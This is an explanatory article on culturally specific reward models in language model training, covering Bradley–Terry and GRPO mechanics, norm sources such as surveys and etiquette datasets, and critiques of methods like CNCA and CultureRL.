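# Culturally specific reward models and whose norms they encode in language model training

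## How a reward model turns judgements into training

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, or picks the best of several, and its output guides the training of a language model. This training makes the language model, called the policy model, more likely to produce answers that score well. Most reward models are general reward models, which learn from broad preference data not aimed at any particular community. Researchers now also build culturally specific reward models, which are meant to judge answers by the norms of a given country or community.

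Suppose colleagues at a workplace farewell in Germany give a gift to the person leaving, who wonders what to do with it. One polite answer recommends opening it immediately in front of the group. Another recommends thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds this case from a collection of written norms and treats opening the gift on receipt as the fitting behaviour. The paper's culturally trained reward model preferred that answer, while general reward models preferred waiting.

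Fluency and warmth do not distinguish the two answers. To choose between them, a reward model would need to connect Germany, colleagues and a gift with an expectation about when people open gifts, and give that expectation more weight than a courteous tone. Neither answer's text supplies the expectation, so somebody has to build it into the model beforehand. More training on the same material will not show whether most people in Germany share it.

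### The training loop

Training starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, called the policy model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the loop that follows. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the policy model generates one or more answers, and the reward model scores each finished answer. An optimiser then adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The program usually also runs a frozen copy of the starting model and subtracts a penalty from the score when the two models' probabilities for the same text drift too far apart.

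The process then repeats with new prompts. In one *CRISP* training run, each step used four prompts with eight answers each, and the run lasted 880 steps, so about 28,000 answers had to be scored. Few research groups could have human annotators score that many, which is the practical reason for using a model. In the standard set-up, the reward model stays fixed throughout training, so an error in how it scores German gift customs affects every update where gifts come up.

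There is some direct evidence that the choice of reward model affects how well the trained model handles cultural tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that scored higher on the team's test of cultural judgement produced policy models that scored higher on cultural benchmarks (r² above 0.6). Accuracy on a translated general-purpose test barely predicted those benchmark scores (r² below 0.1). GPT-4o graded the open-ended benchmarks, though, so part of the correlation may reflect how GPT-4o rates cultural fit.

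### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs a single number. Developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to a pretrained language model. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the last token into a score. Papers also call this type discriminative or classifier-based. A generative reward model can still generate text. Given a prompt and two answers, it might produce a list of criteria followed by a verdict, so in the gift case its output could include the norm it is applying before the verdict.

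Training requires a numerical reward, but a generative reward model gives its verdict in writing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual workaround in *RRC*. The reward model judges whether a sampled answer is better than a reference answer from the policy model, and the probability it gives to the token naming the sampled answer is used as the reward. They find two faults with this method. When the reward model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the probability often collapses and no longer grades the answers usefully. The probability also partly measures how confident the reward model is, rather than how much better one answer is than the other.

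The paper's own method has the generative model compare the sampled answers with each other and rewards each answer by the number of comparisons it wins. These comparisons can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method breaks such circles by repeating the comparisons and overriding the preferences with the least support. On AlpacaEval2, a general chat benchmark, the resulting policy model scored 41.3%, compared with 35.8% for the probability method.

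It is unclear whether scalar or generative reward models judge better. Lambert reports that generative models tend to score lower on tests of reward models. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, the best scalar and best generative models had nearly equal pairwise accuracy (69.97% and 69.77%), but the scalar model's rankings were far more consistent (57.95% against 16.34%). On cultural questions, Zhang and colleagues found that generative models took seven of the top ten places. The four generative models that beat the best scalar model were all large general-purpose systems, and that scalar model, with 27 billion parameters, narrowly beat a generative model with 72 billion. Size may explain as much of that ranking as type does.

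### The Bradley–Terry model

Scalar reward models mostly learn from pairs: one prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model is a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one answer is preferred. With r_A and r_B for the rewards of answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to opening the gift now and 0.2 to opening it later. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator prefers opening it now. Training minimises the average of −ln P over all pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the preference the annotator stated. If the annotator preferred opening the gift now, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the annotator preferred waiting, P is only 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so the update is larger and shifts the scores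 in favour of waiting.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert notes that adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. A reward of 1.2 therefore ranks an answer above a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt, but it does not show that the answer is acceptable in Germany.

Under this formula, different patterns of judgement can also produce the same gap between scores. If seven in ten annotators prefer opening the gift at once, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all ten annotators each preferred it seven times in ten. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes explicit written criteria as an alternative, argues more generally that a scalar reward inevitably reduces differing preferences to one number.

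### GRPO and best-of-N selection

Most of the cultural work turns rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to the gift question receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.39, 0, −0.46 and −0.93. The update makes the first answer more probable and the last two less probable, and leaves the second's probability about the same.

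Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.63, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 produce the same four advantages, although they barely differ. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts with little variation in reward. Some researchers drop the division, but this weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one answer succeeds. For cultural norms, the worry is that small, possibly meaningless differences in score become full-sized updates. GRPO also reinforces the best-scoring answer in a group even when every answer fails, as when all four advise opening the gift later.

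*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) argues that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will train a language model to the same result. That claim is too strong for GRPO. If the four rewards were 0.9, 0.88, 0.86 and 0 instead, the order would be the same, but the third answer's advantage would change from −0.46 to about +0.45. Training would then encourage an answer that it would have suppressed under the first reward model.

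The claim does hold for best-of-N selection, where only the top place matters. The policy model samples N answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes to the user or the evaluator. Researchers like this method for testing a reward model because it changes no weights and takes little compute. Yuan and colleagues used 8 and 16 answers per question, and Zhang and colleagues used 16. The method can only choose among answers the policy model already writes. If none of the 16 answers suggests opening the gift in front of everyone, even a reward model that scores German manners perfectly has to pick a wrong one.

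### Where norms enter

Norms enter at several points before an answer receives a score, and only some of these points look like decisions about culture.

The choice of prompts comes early. If a dataset has no prompts about gifts, a gift norm can influence training only indirectly, if at all, however well the reward model has learned it. Next comes the norm source, which is the survey, reference work, dataset or group of people that supplies the norms or preferences. An etiquette guide may state flatly that one opens gifts at once, while a survey would report what share of respondents say they do.

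Human annotators or a language model then compare the answers. Human annotators' judgements reflect their age, schooling and place of residence as well as their nationality. If a language model does the grading, its interpretation of the norm determines the label. A developer can give the model a written norm, but the model still has to judge whether "thank everyone and open it later" breaks that norm badly or only slightly.

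A reward model's values also depend on the pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama (Meta's open models) or Gemma (Google's). For questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, they ranked possible answers by reward. Llama-based reward models scored words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based ones scored words about relationships higher. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version gave the highest reward to "Freedom" and the Gemma version to "Love". The researchers found a matching split in the pretrained models themselves. The split also appeared when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and it persisted when they varied the source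 and amount of data. Two teams could therefore buy the same annotations and end up with different values in the reward. The study does not show that either family leans towards a particular country, and it tested one-word answers to broad questions, which are far removed from norms such as office etiquette.

The last choice is how to combine the judgements. A majority vote, an average and a weighted score can each produce a different preferred answer from the same annotators, and the result of a majority vote does not record the minority's judgements.

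### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

All of this assumes a community whose norms are meant to count, but researchers rarely define one from scratch and instead use a country or a language as a proxy for a culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, counted 37 that used geographical region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. In *CultureMINE* (2026), Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues reviewed more than 375 papers, over half of them from 2025, and found that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies for culture than on established social science frameworks. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that this may trade depth and precision for scale and convenience.

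Convenience explains much of the use of language as a stand-in for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that every prompt is in some language, while details such as local guidelines or beliefs appear only if someone adds them. It also notes that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) is unusually open about assuming that a language represents its dominant culture, and concedes that for French this means focusing on France rather than Senegal.

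Country labels stop at borders and treat everyone inside them alike. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues that national groupings hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences and overlook diasporas. *CuBEs* (2026), which itself uses countries, adds that a single regional baseline can also hide differences of class and gender.

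Both habits appear in the reward models already mentioned. Zhang and colleagues name their ten "cultures" after languages, including Arabic, Spanish and English, which are each spoken in many countries. Yuan and colleagues report 19 groups, all named after countries. To reach that number, they counted Hong Kong under China, labels beginning with Zulu or Batswana under South Africa, and African American under the United States, though the original labels remain in the data. Labelling the farewell gift rule by language would extend it to offices in Vienna and Zurich, whatever people do there. A country label would apply it to every office in Germany, including those where half the staff grew up elsewhere.

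### Measures of agreement and distance

Studies in this field lean on three statistics. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. With p_o for the share of items on which they agree and p_e for the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The percentage of answers on which raters agree can be very misleading when nearly every answer gets the same label. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 answers and each calls 50 of the 100 appropriate, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.6. If each calls 90 of the 100 appropriate, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and the same 80 matches yield a kappa of −0.11.

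Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement, and it works for any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, it can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Neither measures whom the raters represent, so two friends from the same university could score 1 on every question about German manners.

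Researchers compare whole distributions of opinion, often with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, they average the two distributions, measure how far each lies from that average (using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities) and average the two results. Identical distributions score 0 and, with logarithms to base 2, distributions with no overlap score 1. If 70% of a community would open the gift at once and a reward model's scores, converted to probabilities, put 95% on that choice, the divergence is about 0.09. Some studies, including Elle's, instead report its square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is about 0.29 here.

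## Where the reference norms come from

Even when raters agree perfectly, their ratings are of little use if the norm they apply came from a poor source. A reference norm is a written statement of what a community expects. Developers rarely write one from scratch and instead draw on surveys, etiquette guides, quiz questions and social media comments, most of them compiled for another purpose. A survey records what people think, an etiquette guide records what its writers recommend, and a quiz question about daily life usually records what people do.

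### Attitudes, rules and practices

Much of the field's evidence on attitudes comes from the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. Wang, Zhu and Sang use a version with 261 questions on 13 topics in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*. When asked how important family is in their lives, for example, about 89% of respondents in the United States chose "very important" and about 0.3% chose "not at all important".

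Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that surveys of this kind have established sampling procedures, which makes countries comparable, but that their fixed questions and answer options mostly capture abstract attitudes. The 89% figure, for example, does not settle whether a daughter should turn down a job abroad to look after her father.

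Etiquette datasets contain rules for particular situations. One important source of these rules is the Cultural Atlas, a website that several Australian organisations launched to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Its text draws on interviews with community members and is checked by community experts, religious leaders and academics. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola et al., 2024) turned the Atlas's etiquette pages for 75 countries into short stories. For each country and topic, GPT-4-turbo wrote three stories in which a character follows a rule, three in which one breaks a rule, and three based on a rule from a different cultural region. One Egyptian rule is that guests should leave a little food on the plate. In the matching story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal, so the dataset marks his behaviour as unacceptable.

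Automatic checks left 2,633 stories, and Rao and colleagues had crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India examine 300 of them. The workers compared each story, rule and label with one another and with the Atlas text, and on average they endorsed 84.2% of what they checked. This is decent evidence that the stories follow the Atlas, but it doesn't show how Egyptians eat. There is also no figure for how many people accept each rule, and people writing a guide for foreigners have reason to prefer the cautious version of a custom.

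Other projects reuse these rules. In *NormCraft*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write norms from 610 norm statements. The statements came from a dataset that builds on NormAd and on CultureAtlas, a separate collection that started from Wikipedia. A mistake on one etiquette page can therefore spread to several datasets, and two datasets may agree only because they share a source.

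Quiz questions come closer to practice. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to write questions about daily life in their own country or region, with help from an AI assistant. One question is what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats, and the correct answer is a packet of tissues. A developer can combine the question and answer into a reference norm, "Singaporeans usually reserve seats with tissue packets." FORK (Palta and Rudinger, 2023), a smaller set, covers food customs in much the same form.

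Five annotators from each region answered every CulturalBench question. Chiu and colleagues selected them by nationality and by where they mainly lived before age 18, which leaves out people who immigrated as adults. A question stayed in the dataset only if at least four of the five chose the same answer, and this rule cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696.

The rule removes careless questions, but it also removes customs that a community disagrees about. Suppose seven in ten Germans would open a farewell gift at once. If the five annotators were chosen at random, that answer would reach four votes about 53% of the time, and the dataset would then list it as simply correct. An answer that two in ten people give would reach four votes less than 1% of the time.

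The annotators were not a random sample either. Chiu and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, an online research platform. When Yao and colleagues looked for participants on Prolific, they found only dozens in Singapore and China and hundreds in Japan and South Korea. Coverage also depends on what the question writers found interesting: 38.9% of the Italian questions are about food, and 23.8% of the Israeli ones are about religion.

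Online comments bring in customs that guides leave out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) began *CultureBank* with 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts tagged "#culturaldifference" or "#cultureshock". They used language models to extract the behaviours that people described, grouped similar descriptions with software, and had a language model summarise each group of at least five. This produced about 12,000 entries, and the team later added about 11,000 from Reddit.

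Each CultureBank entry has an agreement level, the share of the grouped descriptions that agree with it. This records disagreement that an etiquette rule or a quiz answer would leave out. For example, one entry says that some people in South Africa are frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes separately, while others are not. But an agreement level of 0.8 can mean that just four out of five comments agreed, and the commenters write in English and often post because something surprised them. Some are visitors, such as the Americans in France who were shocked by their electricity bills. Self-reported customs are hard to fact-check, so human annotators checked whether related information existed online for 200 entries. About 93% of the TikTok entries passed, but a popular stereotype would pass as easily as a fact.

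*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger et al., 2024) collects 699 statements on immigration, LGBTQI rights, disability rights, social welfare and surrogacy from governments, civil rights groups and news agencies in nine national contexts, and uses them to test language models, not to train reward models. Native or near-native speakers on the team chose the texts, which include Turkish and Singaporean ones, but the five authors who labelled the values in them were all White and all lived in the US, the UK or the EU. The statements show the positions institutions take in public, which the population may not share.

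### How CNCA turns survey answers into norms

A survey answer is not yet a norm, so someone has to write the sentence that connects them. Cultural Norm-based Cultural Alignment (CNCA), the method that Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, gives this job to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers compared three ways of doing it for 18 countries:

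- **Topic only.** The model receives a country and a topic, such as religious values, and writes norms from what it already knows.
- **Top answer.** The model also receives five survey questions on the topic with the country's most common answer to each. It writes one norm per question and then merges the five into a general norm.
- **Ranked answers.** The procedure is the same, but the model sees all the answer options in order of popularity.

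The researchers then put the norms into a prompt, told a model to answer as a person from that country, and gave it the survey questions they had held back. With a_i for the country's most common answer to question i, r_i for the model's answer and d_max for the largest possible distance, the score is:

score = 100 × (1 − √(Σ(a_i − r_i)²) / d_max)

| Model | No norms | Topic only | Top answer | Ranked answers |
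|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 61.19 | 61.66 | 61.11 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 64.77 | 65.80 | 64.12 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 66.40 | 68.24 | 65.94 |

The top-answer norms helped most, and the gain grew with model size, partly because larger models write better norms. When the 7-billion-parameter model used norms that the 14-billion-parameter model had written, its score rose from 61.66 to 63.21.

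Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower-ranked answers add noise. That conclusion is hard to assess because the scoring method counts only the most common answer as correct. A norm that mentions a large minority can hardly gain points under this rule, even if it describes the country better. The ranked version also leaves out the percentages, so a split of 51 to 49 looks the same as one of 95 to 5.

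CNCA puts the norms into the prompt or into worked examples for fine-tuning, and does not include a reward model. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score to 66.90. But a reward model could use the sentences CNCA produces as reference norms, and these sentences can claim more than the survey answers support. From the US answers on religion, the model wrote that belief in Heaven is "a significant and widely held cultural norm in American society". The survey supports a claim about how many Americans believe in Heaven, but it does not show that Americans expect one another to believe in it.

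### When sources disagree about one community

The same paper contains a different norm for the same country and topic. Given only the words "religious values" and "USA", the model wrote that religious freedom is a fundamental principle of the Constitution. Both norms are defensible, but they could lead a judge to favour different answers. Suppose a woman in Ohio has lost her faith and wonders whether to tell her parents. A judge using the constitutional norm might prefer an answer that treats belief as her own business, while one using the survey norm might prefer an answer that assumes she will want to return to the church.

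The norms a dataset records can depend on whether participants are asked what their community expects or what they personally think. Yao and colleagues had participants answer each question both ways. One Singaporean participant considered whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. Answering for Singapore, the participant ranked "showing modesty and restraint in public" first and wrote that people should not choose to stay in the background but should remain humble about their successes. Answering personally, the participant dropped modesty from the list, ranked rewarding competence and achievement first, and wrote that nobody should ever be forced into the background.

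What people do, what they approve of, and what they would object to can differ. Singaporeans reserve seats with tissue packets, but this doesn't show whether they approve of the habit or whether anyone would object if a stranger moved the packet. A visitor looking for a table needs to know about the practice and the likely objection, and a survey on whether people consider the habit fair would cover neither. A developer who stores all three as "norms of Singapore" loses the information needed to choose between them.

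### Asking community members about concrete situations

Yao and colleagues built Re3Culture, a dataset covering China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to find out how much these choices matter. The paper's abstract gives more than 700 participants, while its table of collected data lists 924: 210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore.

Local annotation companies recruited the participants. To establish that someone belonged to the community, the researchers checked that their nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and the culture they identified with were consistent. They then selected people in batches, prioritizing underfilled groups. These groups were regions in China, metropolitan and other areas in Japan and South Korea, and ethnic groups in Singapore. The researchers aimed for a wide spread of people and do not claim that the sample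 matches each population. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excludes some older people.

Participants filled in two standard value questionnaires and wrote 21,631 principles about expected behaviour. They also completed 6,402 annotations of concrete questions, ranking the values that mattered and then writing an answer. GPT-5.2 had screened the questions, partly for whether language models answered them differently when playing different cultures. Participants then worked only on questions that they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance, distinctiveness and plausibility. This selection is a sensible way to find cultural differences, but the answers cannot be used to estimate how much the four countries differ on ordinary questions.

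The researchers compared average scores on Schwartz's questionnaire, which measures ten basic values such as security, tradition and self-direction. On scores derived from a six-point scale, the mean distance was 0.306 between demographic groups within a country and 0.354 between countries. Two age groups or regions in the same country can therefore differ almost as much as two countries. Some of the distance within countries may be noise, since averages for small groups are less stable. Random subsets of a country's participants stayed much closer to the full sample, partly because they were drawn from it.

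Many projects ask a language model to play a member of a community instead of recruiting one. Yao and colleagues tested this with general models, models built by Japanese, Korean and Singaporean developers, and 22 versions of one model that they fine-tuned for particular countries. On Schwartz's questionnaire, telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to the human ones, but random subsets of real participants were still closer. The simulated members also varied less than the human groups did. They resembled adults aged 18 to 44 more than older ones, and in Singapore they resembled Chinese, Indian and Malay participants more than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly all the cultures tested, their answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants personally valued. On the concrete questions, role-playing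 did not consistently help. A reward model trained on such simulations would probably learn the best-known picture of a country's values.

Participants' questionnaires predicted which values they would put first when answering concrete questions only slightly better than chance. When a questionnaire ranked one value above another, such as security above tradition, the person's answers to concrete questions followed the same order about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 had to translate each value that participants chose into one of Schwartz's ten categories, and any errors would pull the figure towards 50%. But priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity had a larger share of the weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but a smaller share on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

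These results limit what we can conclude from CNCA's scores. CNCA used survey answers to predict other survey answers, and success at that may be weak evidence about a case involving a daughter, a job abroad and a sick father.

Communities also differed slightly in which situations they considered revealing. Singaporean participants chose questions on religion 2.07 percentage points more often than the average of the four countries, and Chinese participants chose questions on family 1.27 points more often.

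**Preferences as evidence of values.** Yao and colleagues also examined 775 conversations about values or controversial topics from PRISM, an existing dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers. GPT-5.4 sorted the reasons people gave for their preferences. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Values did not become a steadily more common reason as the two answers differed more in values. The shares were 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%, from the most similar quarter of pairs to the least similar. People do not always state, or know, why they prefer an answer, so values may have mattered more often than the reasons they gave indicate. Still, a reward model trained on such choices to capture cultural values would learn a good deal about helpfulness.

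The conclusion of an answer can be just as ambiguous. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wrote that media companies should be held accountable for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean listed only one value, sharing accurate, verified information, while the Chinese participant put public safety and social order first. They might well disagree about a report that is true but alarming.

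Re3Culture's remedy is to have people rank their values explicitly. A language model judged 95.3% of the written answers to be consistent with the ranked values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5%. The order therefore carries some information, but most answers fit either order.

### Who may set a community's norms

CNCA treats a majority attitude as a norm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) rejects this idea and defines a norm as a standard that a group enforces, usually through small signals such as silence, disapproval or exclusion. It argues that standard alignment methods cannot capture norms, because these methods fit a model to individuals or to a sum of individuals. On this view, most Americans could believe in Heaven even if there were no norm of believing in it. The evidence for a norm would be how people treat someone who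 says they do not believe.

Learning norms by watching a group is also difficult. Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer, run by a small language model, in a debate with other AI agents that shared their reasoning only with those that followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. The newcomer mostly failed to learn the rule from past debates alone. When the researchers added components for inferring norms, it did better, but it also copied the group's meaningless habits, even when it was penalized for doing so. The rules were artificial and no humans took part, but any system that extracts norms from descriptions of what people do could also mistake habits for norms.

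Yao and colleagues treat people's personal judgements as a better foundation than their beliefs about what their community expects, because those beliefs can repeat stereotypes, favour the most visible customs and lag behind changes in what people actually value. They concede that someone still has to separate shared values from private tastes. Which view is more useful depends partly on the question. Someone who wants to avoid offending a host needs to know which rules people enforce, even if many of them privately disagree with those rules. Enforcement is a much weaker reason to follow a rule when the question is how to live, since a group can enforce almost any rule.

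Starting from individuals also requires a decision about who belongs. Yao and colleagues define a community's values on a question x as a weighted sum over its members:

p_c(s | x) = Σ p(i | c) × p_i(s | x), summed over all members i of community c

Here s stands for the strength of each value, p_i for the values of one member and p(i | c) for that member's weight. Whoever uses the formula must still make the hardest decisions. They must decide who counts as a member, such as whether to include a person who moved to Singapore at 30. They must also decide how to weight the members, and more data cannot show which weighting is fair. For example, Eurasian Singaporeans will barely affect the result if every person has equal weight, but will affect it a great deal if every ethnic group does.

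The case for local norms is that a model without them still applies somebody's norms. Yao and colleagues argue that a single universal target hides differences between populations, and that fitting a model to each user takes a lot of data. Knowing a user's community gives the model a reasonable starting point. More than 80% of the people they surveyed in the four countries considered cultural alignment at least somewhat necessary.

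One of CNCA's own examples makes the clearest case for common limits. A survey question lets respondents say they would not like to have drug addicts as neighbours, and most Americans do. The original model reasoned about empathy and chose the other answer. After training with CNCA, the model cited American norms of health, safety and community well-being and chose the majority's answer, which counted as an improvement. If a reward model used this attitude as a reference norm, it might favour an answer that helps a landlord turn away a tenant recovering from addiction. The people this norm harms also belong to the community, but the majority answer leaves out their view.

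Yao and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They describe most values as legitimate and competing, but make an exception for a few broadly shared ones concerning safety and human welfare. Pistilli and colleagues go further towards common standards by emphasizing rights in their choice of statements, while acknowledging that countries understand and rank rights differently. Neither paper specifies who should decide when a local norm exceeds such a limit.

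Political philosophers argued about this problem well before language models existed. Will Kymlicka defended measures that protect a minority culture from the wider society, but rejected most restrictions that a group places on its own members' freedom. Susan Moller Okin objected that many such restrictions operate inside the home, where outsiders do not see them, and that the older men who often speak for a group benefit from them. Kymlicka largely agreed and counted domestic restrictions among those he rejects. Chandran Kukathas would tolerate even illiberal communities as long as members are free to leave. Okin answered that women who grow up in such communities are often the least able to leave.

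Okin's first objection applies to norm sources because the community experts and religious leaders who check an etiquette guide may not speak for the people its rules restrict. The argument about leaving also has a counterpart in Yao and colleagues' view that information about a community should never override the values a user expresses, which would let users opt out of a norm by saying so. But users can do this only if they notice that the model is applying a norm. Someone who asks for neutral advice and receives the majority's view may have no reason to object.

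## Rewarding answers that agree with retrieved norms

CNCA puts norms from the World Values Survey into a prompt or worked examples. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey but puts the norms into the reward. During training, a language model compares each answer with statements of what most people in the target country said, and the answer earns a reward for agreeing with them. The policy model receives only the scores, not the statements.

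### From survey answers to value statements

Zhao and colleagues narrowed the survey's full set of questions to 62 in two steps. They first kept the questions on which the prevailing opinion clearly differed between countries, for example where most people in one country agreed and most people in another disagreed. GPT-4o then judged whether each remaining question was closely tied to a cultural theme such as gender roles, family obligations or moral permissibility.

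The first filter removes whatever the countries have in common. An answer could therefore break a rule that nearly every country shares without losing reward, unless it also contradicted one of the 62.

For each question and country, the researchers turned the most common answer and a short topic label into a first-person statement. One question asks whether work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. Its label is "Work prioritization over leisure", and the statement for Turkey expresses agreement that work should always come first. This step discards the percentages, as CNCA does. If a question has four options, fewer than half of respondents may have chosen the most common answer.

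The labels were also used to group the questions. An embedding model turned each label into a list of numbers, placing labels with similar meanings close together, and K-means, a standard grouping method, split them into eight clusters. The clusters cover topics such as religion, gender roles and work ethics, and average just under eight questions each.

### From a prompt to an update

The training prompts come from CultureLLM, an earlier project that used the World Values Survey to generate questions and answers. Zhao and colleagues took 500 questions per country and ignored the answers. Each prompt then goes through five steps:

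1. The program finds the cluster closest in meaning to the prompt. If even the closest one is too far away (a cosine distance above 0.6), it drops the prompt.
2. It takes the target country's value statements from that cluster.
3. The policy model, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, writes several answers.
4. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the statements. An answer that supports at least one earns +1. An answer that contradicts any of them earns −1, even if it supports others. An unrelated or evasive answer, such as a refusal to give personal opinions, earns 0.
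5. GRPO turns these rewards into an update.

Take the question "Is work the main part of life?", one of the paper's test cases for Turkey. Two Turkish statements bear on it: that work should always come first, and that hard work usually brings a better life in the long run. Suppose both are in the matched cluster and the policy model writes these four invented answers:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
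|---|---|---|
| Work comes first, because it brings income and standing. | +1 | +0.78 |
| Hard work leads to a better life, so it deserves most of your energy. | +1 | +0.78 |
| It depends on the person. | 0 | −0.26 |
| Hard work pays off, but time with family matters more. | −1 | −1.31 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.96, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update raises the probability of every token in the first two answers and lowers the probability of every token in the last two. GRPO also limits how much a change in an answer's probabilities can add to the training objective.

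The fourth answer gets the lowest score, even though it agrees with the Turkish majority on one of the two statements and many people in Turkey would presumably say something like it. Training also makes the third answer less likely, even though its reward is 0, because the group's average is higher.

The same evasive answer would have an advantage of +1.5 if the other three answers had all contradicted a statement, because its reward of 0 would be the highest in the group. A single supportive answer among three evasive ones gets the same advantage.

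### Results in nine countries

Zhao and colleagues trained one model for each of nine countries and one model for all nine together. They compared both approaches with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy CultureLLM's answers. The survey score is 100 × (1 − D), where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answers and the country's, so 100 would be a perfect match.

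| Country | No training | Fine-tuning, one country | CultureRL, one country | Fine-tuning, all nine | CultureRL, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 74.86 | 77.95 | 78.14 | 80.66 | 83.65 |
| Bangladesh | 69.61 | 74.84 | 81.20 | 78.07 | 81.53 |
| Brazil | 73.24 | 77.91 | 77.40 | 79.47 | 83.58 |
| China | 70.26 | 72.61 | 77.07 | 76.65 | 80.59 |
| Germany | 75.27 | 76.43 | 80.52 | 80.74 | 84.57 |
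| Iraq | 70.80 | 75.04 | 86.35 | 77.75 | 83.80 |
| South Korea | 72.21 | 75.53 | 78.50 | 81.35 | 80.97 |
| Turkey | 71.45 | 75.91 | 79.98 | 79.92 | 81.59 |
| United States | 74.37 | 76.55 | 76.72 | 80.68 | 84.72 |

CultureRL usually beats fine-tuning on the same countries. Averaged over the nine countries, the single-country models score 79.5 with CultureRL and 75.9 with fine-tuning, and the joint models score 82.8 and 79.5. The difference for single-country models varies a lot, from a gain of 11 points in Iraq to a gain of 0.2 in the United States and a loss of half a point in Brazil.

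Oddly, training on nine countries at once improves the match with almost every one of them. Adding the other eight countries to fine-tuning helps about as much as switching from fine-tuning to CultureRL. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training improves value alignment. But part of the gain may come from learning how people answer surveys in general, which would raise the score for every country without teaching the model much about Turkey in particular.

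A second test used a questionnaire based on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism. The score is the distance from Hofstede's published figures, so lower is better. The average distance was 246 without training, 135 after joint fine-tuning and 118 after joint CultureRL training. A third test covered content moderation, such as detecting hate speech, in nine languages. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 41 to 48 with the joint model. This is a useful improvement, but detecting hate speech in Spanish is weak evidence that a model has learned Argentine norms.

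### Training and testing on the same survey

The norms in the reward, the training prompts (by way of CultureLLM) and the main benchmark all come from the World Values Survey. As with CNCA, a good survey score is therefore weak evidence about how the model would handle someone's actual problem. The Hofstede result is more convincing because its target comes from a different questionnaire.

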